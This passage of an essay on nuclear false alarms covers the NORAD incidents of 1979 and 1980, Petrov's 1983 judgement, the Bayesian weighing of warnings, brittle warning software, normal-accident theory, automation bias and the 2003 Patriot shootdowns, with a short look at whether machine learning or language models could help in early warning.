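AI helps much less with the other obstacles. It cannot get an outsider into a chip factory or open the safe that holds a crew's codes. AI therefore makes a lone hacker more likely to break into a connected military network, but only slightly more likely to launch a missile from it. The greater danger is that officials detect his intrusion during a crisis and mistake it for an enemy government's, as they did with an intrusion in 1998. Better tools make that mistake more likely because an amateur's work will look more like a state's.

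## False warnings of attack

Hackers are only one possible cause of a false warning. Test data, sunlight on clouds, a falling piece of an old rocket and, in 1995, a Norwegian research rocket have all set off alarms. A false warning leads to war only if somebody acts on it. Leaders may believe it and order a launch, or the other side may see their aircraft taking off in response and think an attack is coming.

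American officers evaluate such reports in three stages. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) described them for the Senate Armed Services Committee in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. In the first stage, a missile display conference, duty officers at four command posts compare their data. If the NORAD commander sees a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brings in more senior people, who can take first steps to protect the forces. The third stage, a missile attack conference, adds the president.

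| Conference | Number held, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 3,703 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 147 |
| Threat assessment | 4 |
| Missile attack | 0 |

Officers considered a possible threat almost twice a week. Infrared satellites have to be sensitive enough to detect every launch, so they also pick up other sources of heat.

Most alarms ended quickly because some of the evidence did not fit an attack. Odom (1978), *Daily Report Item*, describes a threat assessment conference that began at 4:42 one afternoon in June 1978 and ended at 4:49, when NORAD found a computer error at one radar. Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, noted that an attack had seemed very unlikely from the beginning because that radar was among the last in the warning sequence. Other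 sensors should have detected the missiles first.

### 9 November 1979

The best-known American false warning began with a software test. NORAD was testing its new computer system, the 427M, with a simulated Soviet attack, and the simulation reached the live warning displays. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, explained the incident to Carter in a secret memo, which is among the papers in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). Together with the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, it gives this sequence:

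1. The simulated attack appears at NORAD, and the computers automatically send the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. NORAD's staff cannot tell at once that it is false, so they begin the procedures for a mass attack.
2. Within a minute, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon notice contradictions, because they receive some data directly from the sensors. NORAD's staff begin to notice them at about the same time.
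3. After three minutes, the test data stops entering the live system.
4. In less than six minutes, a threat assessment conference concludes that the warning is false. The officers see no need for a missile attack conference.
5. Eight minutes after the data first appeared, NORAD gives its formal assessment that no attack is under way.

NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but the radars and warning satellites were working and had detected no missiles or launches. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, later put the total on the screens at 1,400 ballistic missiles.

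Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off immediately, according to the archive's earlier collection, *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012). The president was not on board. Brown told Carter that officials were reviewing the take-off rules for both the fighters and the command post.

Accounts conflict about how the nuclear forces responded. Brown wrote that nobody had put them on higher alert or activated any nuclear-armed aircraft. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, says that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes. Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, says both forces went on full alert. The disagreement about the missile crews may come from different definitions of an alert, since PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* mentions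 only a preliminary warning to them. The claims about the bombers are harder to reconcile. Brown wrote within two weeks of the incident and had access to the military's records, but he had a reason to reassure the president.

The cause of the false warning is unclear. General James Hartinger, who commanded NORAD, wrote to the Air Force chief of staff that four months of investigation had failed to reproduce the exact fault (Hartinger, 1980). He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. Many accounts, including UPI (2019) and Wright's, blame someone who loaded the wrong training tape.

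NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but the request failed for lack of money. After the false alarm, the Air Force installed a separate test centre for $16 million, according to the GAO report *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). In the meantime, Brown assured Carter that the error could not happen again because connecting the test computer without advance warning was now banned.

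Test data nevertheless got past the technical barriers and into the live system twice more within four months, by other routes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes how, on 5 March 1980, a computer at a new radar station identified a simulated target as a real one. The next day, an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position and sent test data from a satellite as if it were real. Staff recognised both errors at once, largely because they had been told that tests were in progress.

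The Soviet Union learned of the November alarm from the American press, if not earlier. On 14 November its leader, Leonid Brezhnev, sent Carter a private message calling the error "fraught with a tremendous danger". In his memo to Brzezinski, *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom dismissed the complaint as the start of a propaganda campaign. Marshall Shulman, an adviser on Soviet affairs, disagreed. In a State Department (1979) memo, he asked whether Americans would not worry too if a Soviet false alert had sent up a dozen planes. He added that such alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

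Shulman's question matters even if Odom was right about Brezhnev's motives. Fighters and a command aircraft taking off in response to a false alert could look like preparation for an attack. After more false alerts in June 1980, journalists asked the Pentagon whether such an alert could set off a chain reaction between the two warning systems. An official could only hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

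### The call to Brzezinski

Many accounts of the 1979 alarm include a telephone call to Brzezinski. The National Security Archive quotes the version in the memoirs of Robert Gates, a later defense secretary, who had heard it from Brzezinski. At three in the morning, Odom woke Brzezinski to tell him that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski waited for confirmation, and Odom called back to say that the number was 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. One minute before he intended to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

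If this is right, a call from one aide brought a false warning within a minute of reaching the president, without any missile attack conference. Writers disagree about the date of the call. The archive's 2012 collection and the History News Network's *The Computer Simulation That Almost Started World War III* date it to 9 November 1979. So did the original version of Kimball's essay, which survives as Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019). In March 2020, Kimball changed the date to 3 June 1980, citing newly declassified documents.

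The time fits June better, because the June alarm began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington. The fault that month put twos where zeros should have been, which could help explain the figure of 2,200, but less easily the 250. However, the National Security Archive published a note in which Odom wrote of the June conference, "I Monitored the Call Last Night – Eerie". If he sent this to Brzezinski, as he sent his other reports on such calls, the wording is odd, because he would already have telephoned Brzezinski three times during the alarm.

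At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon called Odom to tell him that a radar had detected a missile heading for the sea off Oregon. The radar had picked up part of an old rocket falling from orbit. Odom wrote to Brzezinski the same day, in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979), that the duty officers had considered bringing Brzezinski into the call. According to *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2022), Odom said the call made him wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

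Brzezinski may have combined this story with later alarms, or the call may have happened on a night historians have not identified. Until better evidence appears, the story is a poor measure of how close either alarm came to causing a launch.

### 26 September 1983

Shortly after midnight, a siren sounded in a Soviet warning centre south of Moscow, where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command. His job was to check reports from satellites that watched American missile fields. A red panel showed the word "launch", and the computer rated the report highly reliable. "The siren howled, but I just sat there for a few seconds," he told the BBC thirty years later (quoted in Fratus, 2021, *Stanislav Petrov*). A minute after the first alarm, the siren sounded again for a second missile, and the system eventually reported five.

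Petrov had several reasons to doubt the warning. He had learned to expect hundreds of missiles in an American attack, and he reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five. He did not trust the satellite system, which the Soviet Union had started using only that year, and he had no confirmation from other instruments. Ground radar is more reliable, according to Physics Today, but it would have detected real missiles only several minutes later. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false.

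The likely cause was a rare alignment of the Sun, some clouds and a satellite. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains the geometry. The satellites viewed the missile fields at a very shallow angle, so that a rising missile would stand out against the black of space. Sunlight reflected from the ground or low clouds had to pass through a lot of air, which absorbed most of the infrared light that the sensors could detect. That night there were probably high clouds over Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, above most of the absorbing air. It was close to the autumn equinox, and the Sun was in line to reflect off these clouds towards the satellite. As one cloud after another reflected sunlight into the sensors, the system counted more launches.

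This explanation is an inference, though what the Soviet Union did next supports it. The following year it apparently began using another satellite to watch the same fields from a different angle, so that sunlight could not blind both at once.

The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* says only Petrov's doubts about the alarm prevented retaliation. Pavel Podvig, one of the three researchers who studied the alarm, disagrees. "Nobody would've launched anything based on that information," he told Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*. Petrov was several levels below anyone who could order a launch, and alerts went up the chain automatically. The leaders would then have had to issue a preliminary command, and Podvig says they would have fired only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

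Podvig's account agrees with Khromov's notes on Soviet planning and makes the popular version hard to defend. But it describes how the system was supposed to work. In their 2000 article, Podvig and his colleagues called the launch arrangements of the time unclear. Petrov recalled that the General Staff seemed to be calling him for more information. If so, his answer mattered to them, even if he could neither start nor stop a war. He was one of several people who could have kept the false alarm from going further.

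The 1979 and 1983 alarms needed different checks. In 1979 the attack on the screens looked realistic because someone had designed it to, and the sensors showed that it was false. In 1983 a sensor was wrong, so its data could not establish whether the attack was real. Petrov judged the alarm false because five missiles made no sense as an attack. That reasoning would not have helped NORAD in 1979, when its screens showed hundreds of missiles, and it would have misled Petrov if the United States had begun with a small strike.

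### How much a warning proves

The officers in both cases were also judging how likely an attack had been before the alarm. Suppose that a warning system catches 99% of attacks and gives one serious false warning every 1,000 days. Let *p* be the chance of an attack on a given day. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the chance that a warning is real:

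*P*(attack | warning) = 0.99*p* / [0.99*p* + 0.001(1 − *p*)]

In calm times, suppose the probability *p* of an attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000. Over ten million such days there would be 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. It would also give about 10,000 false warnings, so only about 1% of its warnings would be real.

If a crisis raised *p* to 1 in 100, there would again be 100 attacks and 99 correct warnings over 10,000 such days, but only about ten false warnings. A warning from the same machine would then be correct about 91% of the time.

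A second, independent system can change these figures a great deal. Suppose that it also catches 99% of attacks, and that it shows nothing.

| Evidence | Chance of attack in calm times | Chance of attack in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| No warning yet | 0.001% | 1% |
| One system gives a warning | 1% | 91% |
| One gives a warning, the other shows nothing | 0.01% | 9% |

In calm times, officers should expect a warning to be false and look for the mistake. In a crisis, they have good reason to believe it, because the chance of attack is 91%, and even a reassuring second check leaves a 9% chance. Petrov's reasoning about the five missiles would also lower the chance from 91% to about 9% if only one attack in a hundred would start so small, while false warnings often do.

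These figures are invented, and the frequency of false warnings depends on what counts as serious. If every threat assessment conference counts, the real rate in 1979 and early 1980 was about one every 137 days. At that rate, a warning would mean an attack 0.1% of the time in calm periods and 58% of the time in a crisis. A crisis may also produce more false warnings, since more forces are moving and more people are looking for signs of attack. If false warnings became ten times as common as in the original example, the chance that a warning in a crisis meant an attack would fall from 91% to 50%, which is still high.

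Leaders also have to guess *p*, and frightened leaders may guess too high. A secret 1990 American review, described by The World, concluded that Soviet leaders in 1983 believed the United States was seeking enough superiority that it might be able to strike first. The reviewers had no access to original Soviet documents, and some analysts who had advised the government at the time still thought Moscow was bluffing. But if the fear was real, Soviet leaders would have found a false warning far more convincing than the true risk justified.

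Whether leaders should fire at 91% depends on what they would lose by waiting. In the earlier example based on Schelling's argument, a government would fire at 91% if striking first would halve its losses, but not if it would save only 5% of the lives at risk. Forces that can survive an attack therefore protect against false warnings, even though they don't make the sensors more accurate.

Wright thinks that low tension helped in November 1979 because it made officers sceptical from the start. That tension rose within weeks, when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. He also points out that the radars might have picked up unrelated launches at the same moment. This is a realistic worry, because in March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four missiles from a submarine near the Kuril Islands for training. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reported that the possible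 path of one of them covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. On its own, the launch puzzled officers only briefly. During the November alarm, the sensors would have detected real missiles, which would have weakened the best evidence that the attack was imaginary.

### The alarms in *WarGames* and *Fail-Safe*

*WarGames* came out four years after the NORAD incident, and its false attack is very similar. In both, a simulation appears on the screens that officers use for real warnings, and it looks convincing because it was designed to look like war. The Air Force Historical Foundation says the incident inspired the film, but it offers no evidence and gets the film's date wrong.

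The film is much less accurate about how such an alarm ends. Its commander has to wait until the missiles should have landed, then find out whether the bases answer the telephone. In 1979, officers noticed within about a minute that the satellite and radar data did not match the display, so they did not have to choose between trusting the screen and waiting for explosions. The film's suspense depends on that choice, but leaving out the other sensors makes a single bad display seem far more powerful than it was.

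*Fail-Safe* is more realistic about the ordinary causes of false warnings. Its unidentified object is an off-course airliner, and the causes of real alarms in 1979 and 1980 included a falling piece of rocket and a training launch. The novel is also right that forces may move before anyone identifies the object. Its bombers are already at their holding points when the condenser fails. Real precautions can create similar opportunities for a second fault, although preparing a bomber to escape an attack does not give its crew an order to attack.

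Both stories make a false warning seem extraordinary. Neither shows much of the thousands of conferences that officers opened and closed without incident. This exaggerates the danger of any one alarm, but a long series of harmless alarms can produce the complacency that worried Shulman.

Timing matters more than the stories suggest. Both begin in peacetime, when officers have the most reason to doubt a warning and the most freedom to wait. The NORAD simulation would have been far more dangerous during the Cuban missile crisis, even if every machine had behaved the same way.

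## Failed parts and brittle software

Seven months after the simulated attack of 1979, a faulty 46-cent chip caused NORAD to produce false warnings again. The chip is the closest real counterpart to the condenser in *Fail-Safe*, another cheap part whose failure makes a military machine send a false message. But the condenser's failure sends bombers an order to attack, while the chip's failure showed officers false missile counts, which they could check.

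### The alerts of June 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to confirm that the lines were working. According to Hart and Goldwater, the messages had the same format as a warning of a real attack, with zeros in the spaces for the number of missiles. The faulty chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos, differently for each command post.

The fault first appeared on 28 May, when Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. At nearly the same time, the Pentagon's alternate command post showed 9,000. Nobody raised an alert, but NORAD began to investigate.

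The next failure, on 3 June, lasted about half an hour. The table combines the Senate report, Harold Brown's memo *False Missile Alert* to President Carter (Department of Defense, 1980), and the clock times recorded for NORAD in *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980).

| Minutes from the first false display | What the displays showed | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Two submarine missiles at Strategic Air Command, then 200 | Officers called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch |
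| 2 | The display soon cleared | Bomber and tanker crews went to their aircraft and started the engines, then shut them down but stayed aboard |
| 6 | 2,020 land-based missiles at Strategic Air Command | Crews remained in their aircraft |
| 12 | 200 missiles at the Pentagon | The duty officer called a missile display conference two minutes later |
| After 14 | 220 land-based missiles at the Pentagon, all of which had supposedly landed | At 24 minutes, the duty officer called a threat assessment conference |
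| 26 | | The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off |
| 32 | | The conference ended, and Strategic Air Command ended its alert a minute later |

The effects reached beyond the command posts. *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987) reports that about 100 B-52 crews had orders to start their engines and that land-based missile crews went to a higher state of alert. The president's airborne command post taxied into position for take-off before an officer stopped it, according to a White House fact sheet published by the National Security Archive.

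Officers took about three minutes to recognise the error. Borning mistakenly gives this time, three minutes and 12 seconds, as the length of the alert. The officers had three clues: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and each command post was receiving different numbers. Hart and Goldwater explain that the duty officer called the threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference automatically sets off precautions, and one of them put an aircraft in the air.

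NORAD then installed software to catch the error if it recurred, and ran its computers in the same configuration to try to reproduce it. On the afternoon of 6 June the error recurred, and the new software failed to catch it. Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's showed six and the alternate command post's showed 2,020. Bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD immediately said it had no confidence in the displays, and the missile display conference ended within about two minutes of opening, but Strategic Air Command's alert lasted 17 minutes.

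GAO lists a threat assessment conference for that day too. This is probably a mistake, since *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo written that afternoon, says the incident stayed below that level.

Richard DeLauer, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, brought a duplicate of the failed circuit board to a hearing in May 1981. The hearing record, the House Committee on Government Operations' *Failures of the North American Air Defense Command's (NORAD) Attack Warning Systems* (1981), records his explanation that the chip belonged to a device that formatted the computer's results for transmission. The sensors and the main computer had worked correctly. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and did not show what was being sent to everyone else, so its staff never saw the false numbers.

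Investigators were highly confident in this explanation, although stray 2s do not obviously account for the counts of 9,000 missiles on 28 May or six on 6 June.

Brown was more worried in private than he wanted the president to sound in public. In his first memo, he told Carter that the failures "weaken further my confidence in the computer system". He promised to be "brutally honest internally" while seeking as little publicity as possible. He also feared that repeated false alarms would lead someone to ignore a real one. In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) then drafted answers to questions Carter might face. One answer was that human safeguards would catch every false alert, whatever its cause. They had caught every one so far, but that didn't guarantee they always would.

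The Soviet news agency Tass exaggerated the danger when it said the world had been on the brink of nuclear war for several minutes, a claim reported by The Press (1980), a New Zealand newspaper. Nobody had asked Carter for a launch order, and the chip could not produce one.

### The computer programme behind the chip

GAO, the congressional auditor, traced NORAD's wider computer problems to an upgrade programme that began in 1968. In 1970 the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff decided that NORAD must use the same standard computers as other commands. Borning notes that the manufacturer had designed these computers mainly for batch processing, or working through jobs in turn. A warning centre, however, has to respond to events as they happen.

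By 1978, NORAD had postponed 49 missile-warning requirements because the computers lacked capacity. Making the standard software work in real time cost nearly $3 million a year, almost a quarter of NORAD's software budget. Eight contractors worked on the system under four Air Force offices, only one of which was at NORAD. The system had 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions, and it was five years late and $80 million to $100 million over budget.

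GAO's auditors complained in *Missile System Review* (1981) that the Air Force had accepted the deficient system in September 1979 despite their warnings about these problems. The simulated attack reached the live displays two months later.

The power supply was also unreliable. GAO's head, Bowsher (1985), said in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* that when the mains failed, the computers were down for five or six minutes until the backup came on. According to the 1981 newspaper article *U.S. early warning system 'a $15 billion bungle'*, lightning struck NORAD's mountain in the late 1970s and shut down all the computers for more than an hour, and some for more than 12. During blackouts like these, a real attack might arrive without warning, which is the opposite danger to a false alarm.

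GAO attributed the delays to poor management and unsuitable computers, but it attributed the false warnings in June to faulty procedures and too few software checks on outgoing messages. A better-run programme could still have bought a faulty chip, but its managers might have realised that one such chip could cause a false warning of attack.

NORAD made several changes after June 1980:

- Its line-check messages no longer looked like attack warnings.
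- New programs checked that each outgoing message matched the data that had gone in.
- A new display showed NORAD's staff what they were sending.
- The duty officer at Strategic Air Command, who had previously had to alert the crews at any sign of attack, now usually had to compare NORAD's figures with the data coming directly from the sensors.

These repairs were good, but the system remained in poor condition. In 1982 a House committee called it dangerously obsolete and said similar mishaps could happen again, according to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. attack warning system 'obsolete'*. Three years later, Bowsher told Congress that false events were still occurring. The computers at NORAD and the other command posts also processed data differently, so they could produce different assessments of the same attack. GAO's *Attack Warning* (1986) described computers so old that NORAD was making its own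 spare parts and taking others from retired machines.

The replacement programme also ran into trouble. GAO's *Attack Warning* (1989) found that no part of it was in operation after almost eight years of work. GAO's *Attack Warning* (1994) found that it was eight years late and $792 million over budget. One new subsystem produced data ten times faster than the next one could process it, and some data disappeared in tests.

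### A broken part and a brittle program

A broken part no longer does what its designers intended, and a technician can replace it. Brittle software works in expected conditions but fails badly in conditions its makers did not foresee, even though it may be doing exactly what they programmed it to do. Replacing the computer will not help if the new one runs the same program.

The clearest example is from 5 October 1960, when NORAD's warning system reported a massive Soviet missile attack with 99.9% certainty. The radar and the computer were both working, but Borning explains that the radar, in Greenland, had detected the rising moon, which nobody had thought about when specifying how the system should behave.

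In June 1980 the chip failed, and the software around it was brittle. The programmers had assumed that messages would arrive exactly as the computer sent them, so they used none of the standard methods for detecting errors in them. The Pentagon's display showed 220 missiles as having "already impacted", although nobody had reported an explosion. The program meant to catch a repeat of the error missed one three days later.

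In 1994, GAO found a subtler problem in the new software. When two sensors detect the same threat, each sends a message, and the second message makes the warning more credible. Under some circumstances, the software could treat the second message as an accidental duplicate and discard it. Discarding duplicates is sensible in most computer systems, but here it could remove the independent confirmation that officers had relied on in 1979 and 1980.

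Brittle software is also hard to repair. Because NORAD's programs for different tasks depended on one another, many changes took 18 to 24 months and risked disturbing something else.

### Are such accidents normal?

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a more careful theory than the one in *Fail-Safe* of why complex systems fail. He had studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, and he published *Normal Accidents* in 1984. In it he identified two properties that are dangerous together:

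- *Interactive complexity* means that parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot quickly understand.
- *Tight coupling* means that one event follows another so fast, and with so little slack, that people cannot easily intervene.

Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have a serious accident even if its staff are competent. He called such accidents normal because they result from the system's structure, not because they are frequent. Adding safety devices may not help, since each one makes the system more complex and can fail in new ways.

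Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, tested this theory on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He compared it with high reliability theory, the work of Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They had concluded that some organisations run hazardous technology with remarkably few accidents. These organisations put safety first, duplicate important equipment and people, train constantly and learn from mistakes.

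Sagan found many close calls in the nuclear forces, even though they had money, discipline and no accidental detonations. Some of the safeguards had created hazards. One was a bomber patrol over Greenland, meant to report whether an attack had destroyed the warning radar there. The bombers carried hydrogen bombs, and in 1968 one of the aircraft crashed near the base. The bombs did not produce a nuclear explosion, but if one had, and had destroyed the radar, it could have looked like the start of a Soviet attack. Sagan also argued that organisations learn less than they should, because people who report errors may be punished for them.

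Defenders of high reliability answer that a close call is also a success, because somebody or something kept it from becoming an accident. They have a point about the theory's logic. If accidents and near misses both confirm that a system is dangerous, it is hard to see what evidence would count against the claim. Complexity and coupling are also difficult to measure. Still, a long record without a nuclear war is weak evidence of safety if the yearly risk is small but not negligible.

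The 1980 alerts fit Perrow's account of how trouble starts. Because of a feature meant to show that the lines were working, one failed chip could produce a false attack warning. The people responsible for the data could not see the error, their first repair failed, and their attempt to find the fault set off another alert. GAO said the false warnings of this period "nearly caused an international crisis", and Bowsher later said American forces "came uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

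They fit the rival theory's account of how such incidents end. Officers trusted their other sources of data and dismissed the reported attack within minutes. Hart and Goldwater concluded that "the total system worked properly" because people corrected the machines, and they denied that the country had come close to war. Their argument is the stronger one on whether a launch was close. The bomber crews were preparing to escape an attack, and senior people would have had to make several more decisions before the crews could carry one out.

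The two theories can both be right about June 1980 because the system was complex but its last steps were loosely coupled, which gave officers time to telephone one another. Schelling had made much the same distinction in 1960, between systems prone to accidents and systems prone to accidental war.

A crisis could remove that slack. Borning argues that the American and Soviet forces formed a single system, in which an alert on one side could set off an alert on the other, and that nobody had tested it with both sides on high alert. He cites a night in November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, when American commanders received four alarming reports that made one another more believable: unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down, and a Soviet fleet on the move. The jets turned out to be swans, the fighters were escorting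 Syria's president, the bomber had broken down, and the fleet was on exercise.

Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" after officers had dismissed the data on 3 June, and questioned whether the same staff could have handled a real attack that began with stray signals. This qualifies their favourable verdict, because the discipline that helped officers dismiss a false alarm may not help them recognise a real attack.

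Suppose each of two warning systems gives a false alarm in one hour out of every 1,000. If their false alarms are independent, both will give one in the same hour about once every million hours. If just 1% of each system's false alarms come from a shared cause, such as common software, that rises to about 11 times. Redundant sensors therefore protect much less against false alarms if one program processes the data from both.

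### Warning systems that learn

In older software, a programmer writes the rules and may forget to account for something, such as the moon. In machine learning, a program adjusts its own numerical settings until its answers match a large set of examples, so it may not learn about anything the examples leave out.

Nobody has recorded a nuclear missile attack. Developers can train a system on test launches and simulated attacks, but the simulations rely on guesses about what an enemy would do. Developers have far more data on harmless events, such as the thousands that American satellites detected in 1979 and 1980. They can therefore measure how often a system gives false warnings in peacetime, but not how often it would miss a real attack or how it would behave in a war, with sensors damaged and radio jammed.

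A learned system can also be most confident where it has least experience. Suppose a simple one judges objects by a single measurement, *x*, and calculates the probability of an attack as

*P*(attack) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*x* − 5))

Suppose too that every training example had a value of *x* between 0 and 10. The system gives a probability of 73% at 6, just past the dividing line, and 99.3% at 10. At 20, far outside the training range, it gives 99.99997%, because the formula measures how far an object lies from the dividing line and doesn't account for how unfamiliar the object is.

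Large neural networks are more complicated, but many share this weakness. Matthias Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that a common type gives its answers ever higher confidence scores as inputs move away from the training data in almost any direction. Engineers can add a second program to flag unfamiliar inputs, or train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a sign that the answer may be wrong. These methods help, but engineers still have to choose which unfamiliar inputs to test them on.

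Officers have never seen a nuclear attack either, but they can reason about one, as Petrov did when he decided that nobody would start a war with five missiles. Language models in 2026 can also reason this way, and one might well have flagged that 220 missiles had supposedly landed without an explosion. The argument from missing data is therefore stronger against a narrow program that classifies sensor readings than against a general model that reviews the program's work.

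In the 2026 studies by Payne and by Jensen and colleagues, models changed their choices under a deadline or from one run to the next. These results give little reason to assume that a general model will behave consistently in unfamiliar conditions. Asking a model the same question several times would expose some of that inconsistency, but five identical answers could still all contain the same mistake.

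Combining the sensors could be riskier than automating any one of them. Software that combines them can discard a bad reading, as Schneider noted, but the software GAO examined in 1994 could also discard a good one. In June 1980, officers knew something was wrong because their displays disagreed with one another and with the sensors. A system that merged all the data into one assessment, as in the Chinese research that Richter and Tom reviewed, would have to reject the right data, and its users would no longer see the disagreements that could reveal a mistake.

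## Automation bias: trusting the machine too much

When software merges many sensor readings into one verdict, somebody still has to decide whether to believe it. Critics of military AI mostly fear that this person will believe too readily. Psychologists call the problem automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what it fails to report. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, describe two kinds of error that result:

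- In an *error of commission*, a person acts on a wrong output. For example, a warning officer sees 200 missiles on a display and alerts the bombers without asking the radar stations.
- In an *error of omission*, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. For example, the officer ignores a worried call from a radar station because the display is empty.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick produced both errors in a laboratory in 1999. They gave students a simulated flying task that included watching a set of gauges. Some students also had a nearly always reliable computer that monitored the gauges and recommended actions. These students noticed only about 59% of the events that the computer failed to mention, while students without a computer noticed 97%. When the computer's recommendation plainly contradicted the gauges, students followed it about two-thirds of the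 time, although they knew that the gauges were accurate.

### When trust is reasonable

Believing a machine is not a bias if the machine deserves it. Suppose a person and a machine each answer the same yes-or-no question, such as whether an aircraft is hostile. The machine is right with probability *m*, the person with probability *h*, and their mistakes are independent. If they disagree, the chance that the machine is the one that is right is

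*P*(machine right | disagreement) = *m*(1 − *h*) / [*m*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *m*)]

If the machine is right 95% of the time and the person 75%, the machine is right in 86% of their disagreements, and a sensible person would usually defer to it. If checking a second sensor would make the person right 99% of the time, the machine would be right in only 16% of disagreements. Deferring would then be a mistake, even though the machine is just as accurate as before. Automation bias therefore can't be measured by counting how often people agree with a computer, because it depends on what else they knew or could easily have found out.

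People can also trust a machine too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to prefer one's own judgement to a machine's advice, even when there is evidence that the machine is more reliable. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew rejected this. The Navy's investigation supports the slightly weaker claim that Aegis correctly recorded the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, while crew members under great stress reported a descending fighter.

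A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate tool than with one whose accuracy varied. A better tool can still reduce the total number of mistakes, even though each remaining error is more likely to go unnoticed. If a tool is wrong 10% of the time and its users catch half of the errors, 5% of its answers are wrong without anyone noticing. If a better tool is wrong 1% of the time, unnoticed errors cannot exceed 1% of its answers, even if nobody checks them.

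Frequent false alarms gave NORAD's officers a lot of practice at disbelieving their equipment. Software that removed most of these alarms would be an improvement, but officers would also lose most of that practice.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air defence system. Its computer tracks objects in the sky and sorts them into types, such as aircraft and missiles. The system can recommend that the crew fire, or fire by itself if the crew has set it to. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

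The first was a British Tornado, which was returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an incoming anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Tornado's transponder should have answered the battery's electronic challenge and identified the aircraft as friendly, but it had failed, probably because of a fault in its power supply. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence and killed the pilot, Kevin Main, and the navigator, David Williams.

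A British board of inquiry found that the crew had largely followed their Army training, which taught Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The training covered general types of threat rather than the weapons Iraq had, and it did not focus on recognising false alarms. The computer's designers had based its definition of an anti-radiation missile on many different missiles from around the world, which made it so broad that a friendly jet descending to land could fit it. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of what else was in the air. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led the computer to reclassify it.

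On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down an American Navy Hornet near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, reconstructs the case in his book *Army of None*. Because of the Tornado shootdown, crews were keeping their launchers on standby. The system then showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because the radars of several batteries were interfering with one another. An officer ordered the launchers made ready. The computer was set to fire automatically and did so as soon as they were ready.

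The two cases are different failures, though they are usually told together as examples of automation bias. In the Tornado case, the Patriot crew believed a wrong classification and acted on it, which is an error of commission. In Scharre's account of the Hornet case, the officer believed the warning enough to prepare for it but had not decided to shoot. The people in charge failed by losing track of what the machine would do next. More scepticism about the reported missile would have helped in both cases, and a clear reminder on the screen that the system was set to fire would also have helped in the second.

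In a 2005 report on the Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board counted a third incident. An American F-16 pilot's instruments showed that a radar had locked onto him, and he fired at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery, and hit it. The board blamed poor identification of friendly aircraft, poor communication between units and largely automatic operation by crews who had been taught to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more control.

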